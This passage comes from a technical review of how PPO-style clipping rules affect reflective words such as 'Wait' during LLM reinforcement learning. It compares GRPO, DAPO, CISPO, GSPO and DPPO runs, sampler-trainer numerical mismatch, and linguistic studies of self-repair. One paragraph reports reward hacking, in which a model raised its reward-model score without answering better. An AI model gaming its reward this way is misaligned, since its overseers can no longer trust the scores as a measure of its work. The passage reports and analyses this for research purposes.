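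The overall clipping rate varies with the method and the stage of training. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that about 0.3% of tokens are clipped for base models. Yang and colleagues found that under GRPO the rate rose during training in their two smaller models and fell in the two larger ones, while under DAPO it rose in all four. DAPO's higher bound clips fewer tokens for the same ratios, but it may keep the model less certain, which leaves more low-probability tokens to clip later. GSPO, which masks whole responses, removed more than 11% of tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and more than 15% in the 14-billion-parameter one.

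Reflective words can be clipped heavily even when the overall clipping rate is low. In a 4,000-token response, a 1% rate means that 40 tokens lose their updates. Those tokens could include every "Wait" in the response, or they could all be brackets and digits.

### "Wait" in rewarded and penalised responses

Qi and colleagues published the most detailed record of clipped tokens. At step 50 of a GRPO run, they collected tokens whose ratio was above 1.28 in responses with a positive advantage, and tokens whose ratio was below 0.8 in responses with a negative advantage. They listed the 50 most frequent tokens in each group.

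The rewarded and penalised lists each have 50 clipped tokens, and "Wait" is on both. The rewarded list also includes "the", "1", "+", "Let", "Next", "Since", "solve" and "Instead". The penalised list includes the comma, the digits 0 to 5, "of", "However", "but" and "Thus". Roughly two fifths of the entries on each list are digits, symbols, punctuation or line breaks, and only about three signal a change of direction.

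The clip therefore limited both increases and decreases in the probability of "Wait", but MiniMax's explanation covers only the increases. Qi and colleagues consider both limits harmful because they slow the model's learning from its successes and failures. Without counts of clipped tokens, nobody can tell which effect was larger, or whether the clip made "Wait" more or less common overall.

The order of the entries is only weak evidence that clipping holds back "Wait" overall. Both lists seem to run from most to least frequent, which would put "Wait" about 13th among the rewarded tokens and 42nd among the penalised ones. These ranks would support that conclusion only if the two groups contain similar numbers of clips, and they may not. The rewarded list includes "spiral" and "feasible", which probably come from a handful of problems, so the counts near those entries are likely to be small.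 The penalised list consists almost entirely of common tokens, which suggests larger counts. The 42nd penalised token could therefore have been clipped more often than the 13th rewarded one.

Qi and colleagues argue that the clipped tokens are far from random noise and often critical to the task. A simpler explanation for much of both lists is that common tokens are clipped often because they appear often. "Wait", "Instead" and "However" are harder to explain this way. They are much rarer than "the" or "1" in mathematical text, so their place in the top 50 suggests that clipping removes them more often than their frequency would predict.

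A common word can also be improbable in a particular place. A token's probability ratio can exceed 1.28 only if its initial probability was below about 0.78, so every "the" on the rewarded list came from a position where other tokens had a combined probability of more than about 0.22. In a separate run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qi and colleagues found that most clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15 and that many were at high-entropy positions. Liu, Dong and colleagues found the same overlap in DeepSeek-R1-7B. Clipping therefore seems to be concentrated at positions where the model's prediction is uncertain. Some of these are turning points in the reasoning, while others involve only a choice between "the" and "a" or between two ways of writing a formula.

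### Clips per occurrence, share of clips and lost update size

Suppose a batch contains a million tokens and the clip removes 5,000 of them. All the numbers in this table are invented. The size of an update measures how strongly it would change the token's probability, in arbitrary units.

| | "Wait" | "the" | All other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 1,000 | 40,000 | 959,000 | 1,000,000 |
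| Clips | 100 | 400 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Clips per occurrence | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Share of all clips | 2% | 8% | 90% | 100% |
| Update size without clipping | 500 | 4,000 | 95,500 | 100,000 |
| Update size lost | 100 | 200 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| Share of update size lost | 20% | 5% | 2.8% | 3% |

Clipping removes the update for 10% of the occurrences of "Wait", ten times the rate for "the", although "the" has four times as many clips in total and would rank higher in a list of the most clipped tokens. The clipped occurrences of "Wait" account for 20% of its total update size, because clipping tends to remove the least probable instances, which have the largest updates.

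Each word's share of all clips shows what clipping mostly removes, which here is ordinary text. Clips per occurrence show whether a word is clipped more often than its frequency explains. The share of update size lost comes closest to testing MiniMax's claim that reflective words stop contributing to training, but it would have to be split into updates that make a word more likely and updates that make it less likely. If 60 of the 100 lost units in the example would have made "Wait" more likely and 40 would have made it less likely, clipping has removed a net upward push of only 20 units.

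The published token lists and word clouds show the raw counts in the second row, and the overall rates correspond to the last cell of the third row. A team that already records clipped tokens could calculate clips per occurrence by also counting how often each token appears in the same batch.

### How far different kinds of word move

Yoon and colleagues come closer to measuring per occurrence. They used fixed word lists to sort about 3.4 million tokens into eight categories, then calculated how far the ratio was from 1 on average in each. The average distance was 0.028 across all tokens and 0.056 for connectives, a category that includes "wait", "actually" and "however" but also "first" and "therefore". It was 0.052 for words that introduce a step, such as "let" and "check", 0.047 for mathematical nouns, 0.038 for function words and 0.018 for numerals.

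Connectives move about twice as far as the average token and three times as far as numerals, which supports the idea that they are more likely to be clipped. Words like "check" and mathematical nouns move almost as far, so the pattern isn't specific to reflection. The figures also help explain why digits appear on the lists that Qi and colleagues published. A single digit is unlikely to move far, but mathematical text contains so many digits that even a low rate of clipping produces many clips.

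The average distances don't measure how often tokens in each category are clipped. Clipping depends on the few tokens with ratios outside a band from 0.8 to 1.2, and all the category averages are far inside it. Two categories with the same average could have very different numbers of extreme ratios. The tokens also come from training with the team's own method, which multiplies each token's weight by the ratios of the next few tokens, so GRPO might produce a different spread of ratios.

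The worked examples in the same paper complicate MiniMax's account. In a correct response, the model abandons a counting argument with "Wait, let's think differently". "Wait" has a ratio of 0.998, and "let" has a ratio of 1.637. In a wrong response, the model rejects a result with "However, this does not fit the context of the problem". "However" also has a ratio of 0.998, while "does" is at 0.782 and "context" is at 0.798. GRPO's usual bounds would clip the updates for "let", "does" and "context", but not for "Wait" or "However".

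Yoon and colleagues chose these passages because a marker's ratio does not reflect what happens after it, so the passages are not typical. They do show that an audit of single words can miss part of the clip's effect on a correction. If the rule clips the words that give the next step after "Wait", a model could learn to write "Wait" faster than it learns to continue from it.

### Releasing selected tokens from the clip

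Clip counts don't show whether losing those updates does harm, so Lee and colleagues tested this by exempting chosen tokens from the clip and leaving the other settings unchanged. For each video question, they used five responses from the model in training and a sixth from a stronger model. Many tokens in the sixth response were improbable for the model in training, so their ratios often exceeded the upper bound.

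| Tokens exempted from the clip | Average score on three video benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 35.9 |
| All tokens | 40.8 |
| A random subset | 48.4 |
| The same number of content words | 52.0 |

The content words were terms such as nouns from the question and the answer options. Exempting them from clipping scored 3.6 points higher than exempting an equal number of random tokens, which is evidence that it matters which tokens are clipped. But exempting the random tokens gained 12.5 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on choosing meaningful words. Exempting every token worked less well than exempting either subset, which suggests that some clipping was useful.

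The baseline also scored unusually low. On the same three benchmarks, the model averaged about 50.5 before any of this training and about 56 after ordinary GRPO without the stronger model's responses. Most of the gain from exempting content words from clipping therefore came from undoing the harm caused by training on those responses.

Content words made up 71.8% of the clipped tokens in the original set-up. Lee and colleagues call this disproportionate, but that is hard to judge without knowing what share of all the text these words made up. When they had the model paraphrase the borrowed responses, clipping affected far fewer responses and the score rose to 58.2, but content words' share of the clipped tokens fell only to 67.5%.

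The experiment concerns nouns in text from another model, so it can't show what happens when the clip removes "Wait" from a model's own reasoning. In one example, the model trained with the normal clip does write "Wait", then speculates about the story without referring to anything in the video and chooses the wrong answer.

### Whether "wait" is an improbable token

MiniMax's explanation requires reflective words to have low probabilities, as MiniMax reports for its base model. But Ding and colleagues found that "wait" had an average probability of 0.88 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The probability ratio of a token that likely can never exceed an upper bound of 1.20, though it can fall below 0.8. If "wait" were always this probable in a model, GRPO's clip could only slow its decline. Ding and colleagues designed their own training method to keep suppressing such words after the clip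 would have stopped the suppression.

The type of model probably explains part of the disagreement. A distilled model has learned to imitate another model's responses, and R1's responses often contain "wait", whereas a base model has learned mostly from ordinary text. But DeepSeek-R1-7B is also distilled, and "Wait" was prominent among its clipped tokens. Each of those instances must have started with a probability well below 1 to cross the upper bound.

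Results from the 1.5-billion-parameter model itself suggest that context is another reason. Ding and colleagues inserted "wait" into 100 responses that didn't contain it and found that the word's probability over the next 20 positions rose a hundredfold. Since a probability can't exceed 1, it must have started at 0.01 or less. The same model can therefore give "wait" a very low probability in one place and a much higher one in another.

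The average of 0.88 also comes from a selected sample, the 492 instances of "wait" in the 100 responses that contained the most. If each "wait" makes the next more likely, such responses will contain unusually probable ones. For the average to be 0.88, at most about 14% of the instances could have had probabilities below 0.15, the range in which Qi and colleagues found most clipped tokens.

Measuring a word's probability only where the model wrote it raises the average further. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that "wait" has a probability of 0.90 at ten positions and 0.01 at a thousand others. The model will write it about nine times in the first group and ten times in the second. Its average probability is 0.43 over the places where it appears but only about 0.02 over all 1,010 positions. Researchers could therefore call the word fairly probable or rare, depending on which average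 they used. In either case, the appearances in the second group, just over half of the total, would be exposed to the upper clip.

Position in the sentence may also matter. A distilled model can easily predict a lower-case "wait" after "But", while a capitalised "Wait" at the start of a line is harder to predict because the line could begin in many other ways. An inconsistency in the numbers from Ding and colleagues may be a sign of this. They report an average of 106 thinking tokens per response, 37% of them "wait", which implies about 39 "wait"s in each, yet the 100 responses with the most "wait"s contain only about five each. The smaller count may cover only one spelling, perhaps the lower-case form, but the paper does not break the counts down by spelling or position. The list of penalised tokens from Qi and colleagues preserves the spaces before words, and its "Wait" is capitalised with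 no space before it, as it would be at the start of a line.

The stage of training could also widen the gap. In one of Yang and colleagues' models, about 95% of generated tokens had probabilities above 0.9 after roughly 60 steps, and about 97% did after 100. A "Wait" that is improbable at the start of training could become predictable in the contexts where the model learns to use it, and the upper clip would no longer affect it in those contexts. Base and distilled models probably differ in how often "wait" is improbable, but the insertion experiment shows that the word's context can matter just as much. None of these teams has compared the word's probability in the two kinds of model at matching positions.

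## Training runs that differ in the clipping rule

To find out whether a change of clipping rule makes "Wait" more or less common, researchers can compare training runs that start from the same model, use the same problems and schedule, and differ only in the rule. The equations do not settle the question, and counts of clipped tokens do not show what the lost updates would have done. Since 2025, several teams have come close to such a comparison, but they judged their runs mainly by accuracy, training reward, response length and entropy. These measures can show whether clipping slows learning and when training breaks down, but not how often a model revises its work.

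### Speed and final accuracy

MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO by training Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, with each method on the same mathematics problems. It tested the resulting models on AIME 2024, a US school competition with 30 questions. CISPO scored higher than the other two after the same number of training steps, and it matched DAPO's score in half the steps. *MiniMax-M1* reports only accuracy for these runs, with no count of reflective words.

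The comparison with DAPO is more informative because CISPO borrows DAPO's way of averaging tokens, its prompt filter and its length penalty, so the two differ mainly in how they treat tokens outside the clipping band. MiniMax's own setup made sixteen rounds of updates per batch, and if the Qwen runs did the same, masking had many chances to remove updates. But the saving in training steps may not come from words like "Wait", because CISPO lets the probability of every kind of token change more on each batch. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with video questions, exempting random tokens from clipping produced most of the improvement, and MiniMax reports no such control.

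Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, estimated the pass rate that each method approaches as training continues. They found that it is much higher for CISPO and GSPO than for DAPO. CISPO's reward kept rising almost linearly for longer, and late in training it was slightly ahead of GSPO.

DAPO's lower ceiling suggests a lasting loss, because a clip that only slowed learning would delay progress without lowering the ceiling. One possible cause is the competition between tokens described earlier, in which a common continuation takes nearly all the probability before the model has learned how useful the rare one is. But GSPO also has a high ceiling, even though it masks far more tokens than DAPO does. The ceilings are also measured in pass rates, so a higher one could reflect better arithmetic as easily as better self-correction.

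### Raising the upper bound

Liu, Liu and colleagues raised the upper clipping bound from its usual 1.20 in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used both the base versions and the "aligned" versions, which Alibaba had trained further after pretraining. In the aligned models, entropy fell more slowly during training and accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks improved. In the base models, entropy hardly changed and accuracy was sometimes lower. This is the reverse of what we would expect if clipping holds back rare words, because MiniMax found reflective words to be improbable in base models.

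The team then tried bounds from 1.20 to 1.32 on the aligned models alone. The smaller model improved as the bound rose and did best at 1.32. The larger one did best at 1.28 and showed no steady trend. Liu, Liu and colleagues write that there "appears to be a 'scaling law'" for the smaller model, but this trend was found in only one model and over a narrow range. In their baseline runs, reinforcement learning added only about 2% to the aligned models' accuracy, so the choice of bound affects a small gain.

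Liu, Liu and colleagues think a higher bound did little for the base models because the clip removed only about 0.3% of tokens, and because these models were too weak to find better solutions even with more freedom. The training schedule may account for the rest of the disagreement with MiniMax, whose sixteen rounds of updates push ratios much further from 1 than the single update per batch that Liu, Liu and colleagues' batch sizes suggest. They measured accuracy and entropy and printed a sample of responses to one prompt under different bounds, but did not count revisions.

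### Freeing rare tokens in one direction or both

Raising the bound for every token mixes the effect on rare tokens with the effect on all others. To isolate the effect on rare tokens, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base twice using GRPO with clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.28. The second run differed only in exempting tokens from the clip if their probability had been below 0.1 when the model wrote them. The training reward rose substantially faster with the exemption. This is the most direct evidence among published comparisons that clipping rare tokens slows learning. The exempt tokens would include a "Wait" with a probability of 0.02, but also any digit or "the" that was similarly improbable in its context.

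The team then removed the bounds one at a time, still only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing the upper bound lets the probability of a rare word in a rewarded response rise without limit, which the model needs, according to MiniMax. This kept entropy high but did not make learning significantly faster. Removing the lower bound lets the probability of a rare word in a penalised response fall without limit. This made learning much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed and the reward fell. Training was both fast and stable only when the team removed both bounds.

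Most of the early gain in speed therefore came from letting the model unlearn rare tokens that appeared in failed attempts. Qi and colleagues say this contradicts the intuition behind DAPO's higher upper bound. Letting rare tokens become more likely seems to matter later, because it keeps some alternatives available. CISPO's runs cannot separate these two effects because, as *DISPO* (2026) notes, CISPO applies the same limits to tokens from correct and incorrect responses.

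Keeping every update could make "Wait" either more or less common. GRPO's lower bound limits how fast training can suppress a rare word in wrong answers, so without it, a model that writes "Wait" mostly on problems it fails would lose the word sooner. In five larger experiments by the same team, GRPO with an upper bound of 1.27 consistently produced excessively high entropy, while CISPO did not. So a rule that keeps every update, as CISPO does, does not necessarily make a model's choice of next word more varied.

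A clipping rule that speeds up learning can also make a model exploit flaws in the reward sooner. Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general requests, with a second model scoring the answers. DPPO reached a reward of 51 at step 150 and 70 at step 450, against 37 and 45 for GRPO. But the later checkpoints did worse than the one from step 150 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The team attributes this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. If a reward favours responses that merely sound careful, a model would presumably learn to sound careful faster under a looser rule.

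### Masking a hundred times as many tokens

Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that had first been trained on worked examples. With the same computation and number of questions, GSPO achieved higher training accuracy and better scores on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Changing the clipping bounds did not close the gap in clipped tokens. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that GRPO is held back by losing updates to clipping. The team had tuned GRPO's bounds carefully, so poorly chosen bounds are not an obvious explanation for its weaker performance.

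MiniMax's account could still hold if the damage comes from *which* updates the clip removes. GSPO masks whole responses, so it removes roughly the same share of updates for "Wait" as for every other word. GRPO masks single tokens, mostly improbable ones, and trains on the rest of the response. In the invented batch of the previous section, GRPO removed the updates for 10% of the occurrences of "Wait" and about 0.5% of tokens overall. A GSPO run that masked 15% of tokens, close to what Yang and colleagues observed in a 14-billion-parameter model, would also remove about 15% of the "Wait" updates, which is more than GRPO removed but in proportion to the surrounding text.

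Given these numbers, reflective words would contribute even less to training under GSPO than under GRPO, so the harm from GRPO's clipping would have to come from an imbalance. The model would keep learning the ordinary words of a successful response but not the words where its reasoning changes direction. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by masking random tokens at the same rate as GRPO masks improbable ones.

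Zheng and colleagues instead attribute their result to noise in the token weights. A token's ratio comes from a single draw, so using it as a weight adds noise that builds up over a long response. GSPO gives all the tokens of a response the same weight. The comparison therefore changes both the weights and the mask, and does not show which change mattered. Khatri and colleagues' results do not settle the question either. CISPO keeps a separate weight for each token and still did slightly better than GSPO, but its cap removes the most extreme weights. Unlike DAPO, both CISPO and GSPO avoid removing single tokens from a response they otherwise use, and both keep weights from growing very large. Either difference could explain their higher ceiling.

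The comparison is also harder to interpret because Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. After a single update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response changed, which made token ratios jump for reasons mostly unrelated to what the model had learned about a word. GRPO trained normally only when the team forced the model to reuse its original choice of experts. GSPO worked without this step because the jumps largely cancel out over a whole response. Part of GSPO's advantage may therefore come from tolerating noise that would matter less in a conventional model. The published curves show reward, benchmark scores and clipping rates, but they don't measure how the model revises its reasoning.

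### Suppressing "thinking" words on purpose

In the runs described so far, researchers treated the clip as an obstacle to learning in general. Ding and colleagues instead changed it to discourage the thinking tokens "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "okay", "alternatively", "maybe", "but" and "however". They had found that wrong responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B contained twice as many of these tokens as correct ones.

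GRPO's lower clipping bound limits how far training can suppress a word within one batch. If a "wait" starts a batch with a probability of 0.88, the average Ding and colleagues measured, the clip blocks further suppression until the next batch once the probability falls below 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.70. Their method, DuP-PO, replaces the old probability of every listed word with a fixed value of 0.125. The ratio of the current probability to this value reaches 0.8 only when the current probability has fallen to 0.1, so training can push the word down almost without interruption.

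Besides lifting the block, the substitution strengthens the downward push on highly probable listed words. At a probability of 0.88, the ratio becomes 0.88 ÷ 0.125, or about 7, and since the ratio is also the weight, the push is about seven times as strong as normal. In correct responses, the upper bound of 1.2 now corresponds to a probability of 0.15, so the clip blocks any increase for a listed word that is already more probable than that. The method does not suppress a "wait" with a probability below 0.1, so it acts mostly on places where the model writes the word almost automatically.

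DuP-PO also changes the data and the advantages. For each question, the model writes four ordinary responses and four restricted ones, in which it cannot use the listed words. Training doubles the advantage of correct restricted responses and the penalty on listed words in incorrect ordinary responses. If a restricted response is correct, the listed words in correct ordinary responses receive no credit.

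| | Average score on six mathematics benchmarks | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.9 | 6,105 |
| Listed words blocked, no training | 44.0 | 4,234 |
| GRPO | 46.6 | 5,724 |
| DuP-PO | 47.9 | 5,162 |

DuP-PO's responses were about 10% shorter than GRPO's, and its average score was 1.3 points higher. Some of that gain may come from shorter responses reaching an answer before the length limit more often, because the tests capped responses at 8,192 tokens and the untrained model already averaged 7,410 on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, DuP-PO scored lower than GRPO, with 21.7 against 23.2. AIME 2024, one of the six benchmarks, was also used to choose which checkpoints to report.

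The sampling, the advantages and the ratio all changed together, so it is unclear how much the clip contributed to the result. The team compared scores and lengths. A drop of 562 tokens could mean fewer pointless checks, fewer useful ones, or plainer wording, and the averages don't show which.

### Collapse without a mask

Qi and colleagues ran a separate stability test to examine the risk in pushing hard against words that a model considers probable. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Ding and colleagues used on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A stable method should eventually approach 100% accuracy on such problems. They used each batch for four updates and chose 16-bit arithmetic because its coarse rounding exposes numerical weaknesses.

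DPPO came close to a perfect score. CISPO, used here with a cap of 3, collapsed. The version with no mask and no cap lasted longer than CISPO and did substantially better, but it eventually failed too.

To find what caused the uncapped version to collapse, Qi and colleagues added the smallest mask that would prevent it. The mask blocked a token's update only if the response was penalised and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. The updates it blocked never made up more than 0.5% of the total. Training stayed stable with this threshold but not with one of 0.8. Because blocking these updates prevented the collapse, the evidence that they caused it is stronger than a correlation would be.

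A token's probability can fall by 0.5 only if it was at least 0.5 to begin with, so none of the harmful updates involved a token that was rare when the model wrote it. A "Wait" with a probability of 0.02 could vanish entirely without coming near the threshold. In this test, at least, training did not need a clip on rare tokens to remain stable, which fits the earlier finding that the team could remove the clip in both directions for tokens below 0.1. But a habitual "wait" at 0.88 could fall by 0.5. DuP-PO pushes down such tokens, and Ding and colleagues trained for no more than 100 steps, too few to say whether the method would stay stable for long.

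Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily penalizing high-probability tokens damages the model's existing knowledge. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so these penalties also fall on the sound parts of a failed response.

The results were less clear-cut in the five larger experiments, on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. CISPO collapsed suddenly in one run with the 30-billion-parameter base model and gradually lost accuracy on AIME 2025 in the 8-billion-parameter run. GRPO also collapsed, in a model that had already learned to reason, so a mask does not guarantee stability. DPPO remained stable in all five experiments. Responses grew longer under DPPO in four of them and shorter in the fifth, where the model's usual answers exceeded the length limit. The team recorded reward, AIME scores, response length and entropy, but not how often the models revised their reasoning.

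These failures contrast with CISPO's success in the studies by MiniMax and by Khatri and colleagues. The studies used different settings, including the cap, which Qi and colleagues set to 5 in their larger runs. Three teams also found that their own method performed best: CISPO for MiniMax, GSPO for the Qwen team, and DPPO for Qi and colleagues. A team usually knows best how to tune its own method. Khatri and colleagues compared methods that other groups had proposed, so their ranking deserves somewhat more trust in this respect.

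### When sampler and trainer disagree

Laboratories also differ in their software. Most developers generate responses with one program, the sampler, and compute updates with another, the trainer. Each is built for speed at its own job. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* that the sampler extends a text one token at a time, while the trainer processes finished text in large batches. The two can therefore compute different probabilities for the same token, as MiniMax's did.

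The discrepancy comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each small number is rounded away and the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Samplers and trainers add numbers in different orders, according to *IsoExec* (2026), a post by the developers of vLLM, a widely used sampler. A language model performs billions of such additions for each token, and small differences reach the final probabilities.

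When the trainer and the sampler assign different probabilities to the same tokens, even newly sampled data are slightly off-policy. Yao, Liu and colleagues pointed this out in August 2025 and proposed capping the ratio between the two probabilities, which is essentially CISPO's cap used for a different purpose. The ratios of rare tokens move furthest, as they do during real learning, so the clip can mask those tokens before the model has learned anything from the batch.

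This happens only when the "old" probabilities come from the sampler. If the trainer recomputes them, every ratio starts at exactly 1, so the mask responds to policy updates but not to the mismatch between sampler and trainer. Qi and colleagues switched a stable DPPO run to recomputed values and changed nothing else. The mismatch grew, and performance collapsed. The mismatch therefore helped cause the collapse, and DPPO's mask had kept training stable partly by limiting it.

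A mask that does respond to the mismatch can fail in another way, by discarding a large share of the tokens. According to vLLM's post, this happened to Fireworks, a company that runs and trains models for others. In its run with the model GLM-5.2, clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. When Fireworks made the sampler and trainer match bit for bit, the clip removed no tokens and training remained stable. The 45% must therefore have come almost entirely from numerical differences between the two programs and the effects of those differences. For comparison, Liu, Dong and colleagues found that about 1% of tokens were clipped in Nvidia's training run.

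Unmasked training may collapse because it has no mask or because the sampler's and trainer's calculations don't match. An experiment in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bears on this question. REINFORCE Zero, from Nvidia and the company Inferact, generates and trains at the same time, so its data are always out of date. It weights each token by its ratio, with no mask or cap, which is the kind of rule that collapsed in Qi and colleagues' test. Once the developers had made the sampler's and trainer's calculations agree, it trained stably for 20,000 updates. It also learned on tasks involving software tools when the data came from a model 64 versions old.

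| Rule | Sampler and trainer disagree | Sampler and trainer agree |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, no cap | Collapsed in the test by Qi and colleagues | Stable for 20,000 updates, as Shen and colleagues report |
| No mask, capped weight | Collapsed sooner in the same test | – |
| Mask only on large falls in penalised responses | Stable in the same test | – |
| Clip in Fireworks' run | Collapsed near step 20 | Stable, with no tokens clipped |

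Together, the results suggest that the collapse required both numerical mismatch and unmasked updates. Removing the mismatch prevented it, and so did masking a very small set of updates while the mismatch remained. Shen and colleagues' explanation is that outdated parameters change probabilities smoothly, so the ratio can correct for them, whereas numerical mismatch fluctuates and persists despite the correction. The top row of the table compares separate studies that used different software, so it is weaker evidence than Fireworks' comparison, which removed the mismatch within a single set-up. It also concerns uncapped weights, so it does not show whether CISPO's cap would be harmless without the mismatch. Khatri and colleagues' final recipe is encouraging on that point because it combines CISPO with a fix that raises numerical precision.

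Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the instability mainly to drift, a small constant bias between sampler and trainer that adds up with every step. He cancels it by adding a correction term to the update. When the sampler used quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save time, the correction alone matched or beat ratio-based methods in models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Its lead grew as the mismatch between sampler and trainer grew worse. Shen and colleagues attribute the instability to fluctuation instead of a steady bias, but like Ryabinin, they locate it in the mismatch more than in the clipping rule.

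They also disagree about the practical remedy. Ryabinin considers eliminating the mismatch impractical because it would slow the sampler too much. Shen and colleagues put the loss at 8.7% of the sampler's throughput for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which many developers could accept. Developers who use heavy quantization to generate text cheaply will still have a mismatch, so the choice of mask or cap will continue to affect whether their training collapses.

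Fireworks' result also strengthens the earlier doubt about MiniMax's initial observation. MiniMax's sampler and trainer disagreed enough to keep the reward from rising, so better-matched software might have restored many of the masked updates, including those for "Wait", without any change to GRPO's original rule. The later comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, a conventional model, is less open to this doubt.

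## Self-repair in human speech and how to recognise it in reasoning text

To count how often a model revises its work, researchers must first decide what counts as a revision. Researchers who study conversation faced the same problem decades ago. People say "uh", "no" and "I mean" when they correct themselves, but they also say these words at other times, and they often correct themselves without them. The linguistic account of repair therefore describes the correction separately from the words that signal it.

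### Starting a repair and completing it

In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, the sociologists Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) studied recordings of natural conversation. They use the term "repair" instead of "correction" because speakers often rework something that was not wrong. For example, one man says "the bell r- the doorbell rang", although "bell" was not a mistake. Others stop to search for a name. Speakers also leave some real mistakes uncorrected, as when a saleswoman describes a perfume as "the newest fragrances" and carries on.

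Schegloff and colleagues distinguish who starts a repair from who completes it. A speaker who says "this year, I mean this quarter" does both. When one man says that Al is here and another asks "He is?", the listener starts the repair and the first man completes it with "Well he was". A speaker can also start a repair that the listener completes, for example when the speaker can't remember a first name and the listener supplies it. Some repairs fail because the speaker starts one and gives up.

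The three argue that conversation favours self-correction, which is a claim about how turns are organised, not about what people want. Speakers get the first chances to fix a problem, during their own turn and just after it. Listeners usually wait for the turn to end, often leave a short gap, and then point to the problem without correcting it. In one recording, a boy counts "six, eleven eight nine ten" in a game of tag. A girl lets him finish before she asks "Eleven?" He repeats the mistake and says "seven" only after another child prompts him. The argument rests on transcribed cases like this one, not on a count of each type.

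A chain of thought has only one participant, so the model has to both start and complete every repair. This means the preference for self-correction can't be tested there, although it can be in dialogue. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) applies repair analysis to exchanges between users and models. The distinction between starting and completing a repair still applies to a chain of thought. For example, "Wait, let me check that" starts a repair, but the reader has to read on to see whether the model completes it.

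### The parts of a spoken repair

In *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, the psycholinguist Levelt (1983) counted how often people repair their own speech. He had 53 Dutch speakers each describe 53 patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. The 2,809 descriptions contained 959 repairs, or about one for every three.

A typical repair, in translation, is "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue". It has three parts:

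- The original utterance contains the reparandum, which is the stretch the speaker goes on to replace (here "left").
- The editing phase is the hesitation after the speaker stops. It may contain an editing term, such as "uh", "no" or "sorry".
- The repair proper supplies the replacement ("pink"). The speaker often goes back to an earlier point first, in this case to "from".

Later annotation schemes were more precise. *A System For Labeling Self-Repairs In Speech* (Bear, Dowding and colleagues, 1993) marks the extent of each repair and the relevant words inside it, so that the labels show how the replacement relates to the original. *Preliminaries to a theory of speech disfluencies* (Shriberg, 1994) reports that more than 5,000 disfluencies in American English follow regular patterns, which gives reason to expect that people can label them consistently.

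Levelt sorted repairs by what the speaker seemed to be fixing. In an error repair, the speaker corrects something false or ill-formed, as in "Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black". In an appropriateness repair, the speaker replaces acceptable wording with better wording, for example by changing "a blue spot" to "a blue disc". In a covert repair, the speaker hesitates or repeats a word, then continues without an audible correction.

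| Type of repair | Number | Share of all repairs | With an editing term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 399 | 42% | 62% |
| Appropriateness | 290 | 30% | 28% |
| Covert | 236 | 25% | At least 72% |
| Switch to a different message | 10 | 1% | – |
| Unclassifiable | 24 | 2.5% | – |

These figures imply that about 52% of the error and appropriateness repairs had no editing term, although the speaker changed the wording in all of them. A program that counted editing terms would have missed these repairs, and more than a third of the repairs it found would have been hesitations in which the speaker changed nothing.

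Which term speakers used was more informative than whether they used one. They used "dus" (Dutch for "so" or "thus") for appropriateness repairs but never for errors. Of the 20 uses of "nee" ("no"), 17 corrected a wrong word. "Uh" was most common when speakers stopped partway through the faulty word, and became rarer the longer they continued after it.

Levelt could also measure how often speakers corrected their errors, because he had the patterns they were describing. They corrected 218 of 472 wrong colour names, or 46%.

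### Markers without revisions, and revisions without markers

"Wait" has several uses in a model's reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts them by whether the word comes before or after the jump in the probability of the final answer. Before the jump, "wait" tends to extend or reconsider the reasoning, and afterwards it usually opens a double-check or a summary. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for features inside a model that make "wait" more or less likely. Intervening on these features produced different kinds of continuation, including restarting, recalling knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking, only some of which change an earlier step.

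In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how well the word "wait" separates wrong steps from right ones. They had OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, continue the correct beginning of a solution and a copy with one arithmetic error added. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of the flawed cases and 25.4% of the correct ones.

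In this model, "wait" is therefore more likely after a wrong step than after a correct one, but most uses of it could still follow correct steps. Suppose one step in ten contains an error. In 1,000 steps, "wait" would follow about 74 of the 100 wrong steps and 229 of the 900 correct ones, so about three quarters of its uses would follow a correct step. The proportion could be higher if a model's own mistakes are harder to notice than the planted ones.

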